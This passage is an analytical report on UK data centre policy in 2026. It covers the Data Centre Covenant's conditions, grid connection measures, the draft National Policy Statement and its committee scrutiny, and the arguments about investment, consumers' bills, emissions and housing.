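2. **Communities.** Developers of strategic sites should agree a Local Benefit Plan, with "substantial investment" linked to the size of the site. This would come on top of existing planning obligations.
3. **Environment.** New sites should be designed to use no more than 1.3 units of electricity in total for every unit their computers use. They should limit their use of public water and reuse waste heat where there is a customer for it. Strategic sites should report each year on energy, water and emissions.
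4. **Jobs.** Developers should fund apprenticeships and favour British suppliers.
5. **Security.** Data centres should give the NHS and other public services secure access to computing.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog post based on the text, lists four kinds of help the government offers in return. A Ministerial Control Centre, chaired by the minister for AI, would oversee them. The government would reserve and reallocate connections, look for places with spare capacity before 2030, and help strategic data centres take over other developers' pre-2030 connection contracts. It would also allow temporary on-site power generation for "exceptionally strategic projects" that could not get grid capacity in time by these means.

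Transferring contracts could be the quickest of these measures. Ofgem counts 8.2 GW as due to connect by 2030, more than the 6 GW of AI capacity the government wants by then, so the main problem may be that the wrong developers hold the contracts. However, the government would be helping holders of unused connections find a buyer, which could reward the land banking that Ofgem's fee is meant to deter, particularly if holders can charge for the contract.

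Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that lawyers think faster connections could enable development, but that uncertainty about the conditions could complicate investment decisions. The Treasury promised to define strategic data centres "in due course" and gave no figures for the Local Benefit Plan. If Ofgem's fee takes effect before the Treasury publishes its definition, a developer may have to provide the guarantee without knowing whether its project qualifies for help.

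The tests may also be hard to enforce. Bot Mutiny found no penalty for failing one, so the government's main sanction is to withhold its support. But a developer needs most of that support before the site opens, and several of the tests, such as annual reporting and reuse of waste heat, apply afterwards.

### The draft planning policy

On the same day, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) opened for consultation until 8 January 2027. A National Policy Statement guides ministers' decisions on nationally significant infrastructure, which means large projects that need ministers' consent instead of planning permission from a local council. This one applies only to England, whereas the connection rules cover all of Great Britain.

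In October 2025 the government proposed letting data centre developers ask to join this national process, according to techUK's *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure*. EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026) reports that the draft statement would send sites with at least 100 MW of computing load through the process. At the Covenant's efficiency standard, a site with 100 MW of computing load would need up to 130 MW from the grid. Ofgem's July list had 206 projects with contracts for 100 MW or more. Somewhat fewer would therefore qualify, and fewer still in England alone.

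The draft also contains a presumption in favour of consent. This could remove one common reason projects fail, but it would not give them a grid connection. It could even lengthen the queue if developers who expect permission apply for more connections.

### The committee hearing on 7 December

A committee of MPs from seven select committees, chaired by Toby Perkins, is examining the draft. It will send the government its recommended changes, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026). Its first public hearing was on 7 December 2026. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), a notice issued before the hearing, lists the witnesses and likely questions. Matthew Evans of techUK was due to appear in the first panel with witnesses from the Social Market Foundation, a think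 tank, and the Crown Hosting Framework. Steve Smith of National Grid, Claire Dykta of NESO and Eleanor Warburton of Ofgem were due to answer questions about energy demand and grid capacity in the second.

Campbell, writing for Foxglove that evening, reported only Ofgem's new count of the queue and a comment from "the tech industry's lobbyist", presumably Evans, who called the government's policy a "great vehicle" that "works very well for us". Campbell described Ofgem's witness as its director general for infrastructure. The notice gives a different title, so either Campbell's is wrong or Ofgem sent someone else.

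The techUK remark is good evidence that the industry likes the policy, although an opponent selected the quotation and gave little context. It is no evidence of how many data centres companies will build. The other witnesses also had interests. Ofgem, for example, was still deciding on a fee that its queue figures help to justify.

### Investment and security

The government's best argument is about security more than growth. In its paper, HM Treasury argues that the NHS, defence and other critical services cannot rely entirely on computers overseas, and that domestic capacity would give Britain more options if computing became scarce worldwide. This would justify having some capacity even if forecasts of commercial demand proved too high, but it is much less useful for deciding how much to build.

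The economic figures mostly come from organisations with a stake in them. The UK Government credits an earlier, informal version of its accelerator service with having "secured or safeguarded" over £35 billion of investment in steelworks, battery factories and data centres. It does not show how much of that investment would have gone ahead anyway. The industry usually cites techUK's estimate that data centres add £4.7 billion a year to the economy. The House of Commons Library explains that techUK averaged a range of international studies because Britain has no separate industrial category for data centres.

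The trade association techUK says on its *Data Centres* programme page that demand is strong and that electricity prices and grid access are holding back construction. Its members are well placed to know what delays them, but they would also benefit from cheaper power and faster connections.

### Consumers' bills

Energy UK, the energy industry's trade body, argues in its *Response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026) that data centres could lower bills by sharing the system's fixed costs. This matters more now that electric cars and heating are spreading more slowly than expected. Energy UK says the benefit depends on the data centres connecting to the grid, and that future demand is highly uncertain. The government's offer of on-site generation would delay any such benefit.

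The Treasury likewise says that new demand "may help" to spread fixed costs. The energy department was more cautious in March, when its analysis found that faster connections could slightly lower or slightly raise bills, depending on the local network, and that there was "too much uncertainty" to say which effect would be larger. The government has not shown what changed between March and October.

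Ofgem's main legal duty is to protect present and future consumers, so it has reason to care who bears the risk when a project fails. The fee would make developers carry more of that risk. If ministers reserved capacity for a future zone, the public would carry some of it until a developer took over. *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved* (Koopman, 2026) reports that, after a data centre near Heathrow was approved in August, Ofgem also warned that such projects could hold up other investments on the grid.

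### Emissions

Campbell argues that building even a fraction of the queue would cause "a vast increase in climate pollution". Foxglove's statement gives no estimate of the increase, which would depend on how much developers build and what generates the power. The argument is most convincing for data centres that would run on gas. Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, cites a BBC report that developers of several large sites, including some near Slough and Cardiff, are considering gas turbines. A government spokesperson replied that the government would allow exceptions to the use of clean power only "in extremely limited circumstances".

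Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament, told Alexander that data centres had taken up all the renewable capacity added in Ireland since 2017. Official statistics partly support him, showing that data centres account for most of the country's recent growth in electricity use. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland fears that Britain will repeat Ireland's mistakes. She contrasts Britain's policy with that of Denmark, which is putting data centres at the back of the queue.

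Callum MacIver, a researcher at the UK Energy Research Centre, told a Scottish Parliament committee in September that rapidly adding demand would probably increase the use of fossil fuels. But he added that well-located data centres could use renewable power that the grid cannot carry elsewhere (UKERC, 2026). NESO's chief executive has invited developers to Scotland for this reason, and NESO suggested that up to 20% of future data centre demand could go there.

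A NESO source told Alexander that the 20% was not a forecast or a target, but related to long-term scenarios with 6 to 15 GW of data centres across Great Britain by 2050. A fifth of that is 1.2 to 3 GW, while developers have already planned or announced at least 6 GW in Scotland. NESO's argument therefore supports some of those projects, but not necessarily all.

### Housing and industry

Housebuilders, factories and hospitals have a strong claim to priority, because they need power and did little to cause the surge in applications. The government's proposals would help them in some ways. The fee would apply only to data centres, any kind of demand project could be named strategic, and the accelerator service already supports manufacturers, prisons and hospitals.

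An ordinary housing development is unlikely to get onto a national list. It may be worth a few million pounds and create few permanent jobs, so it would score poorly on the economic criteria. It would also need a sponsor to be considered. If a data centre leaves the queue and a strategic data centre takes its capacity, the homes waiting behind it are no closer to a connection.

The first set of draft rules also covers only the transmission network, while homes and most businesses connect to the regional networks. The UK Government said it would extend priority for strategic projects to the regional networks "as soon as possible", but it had not yet drafted the changes needed.
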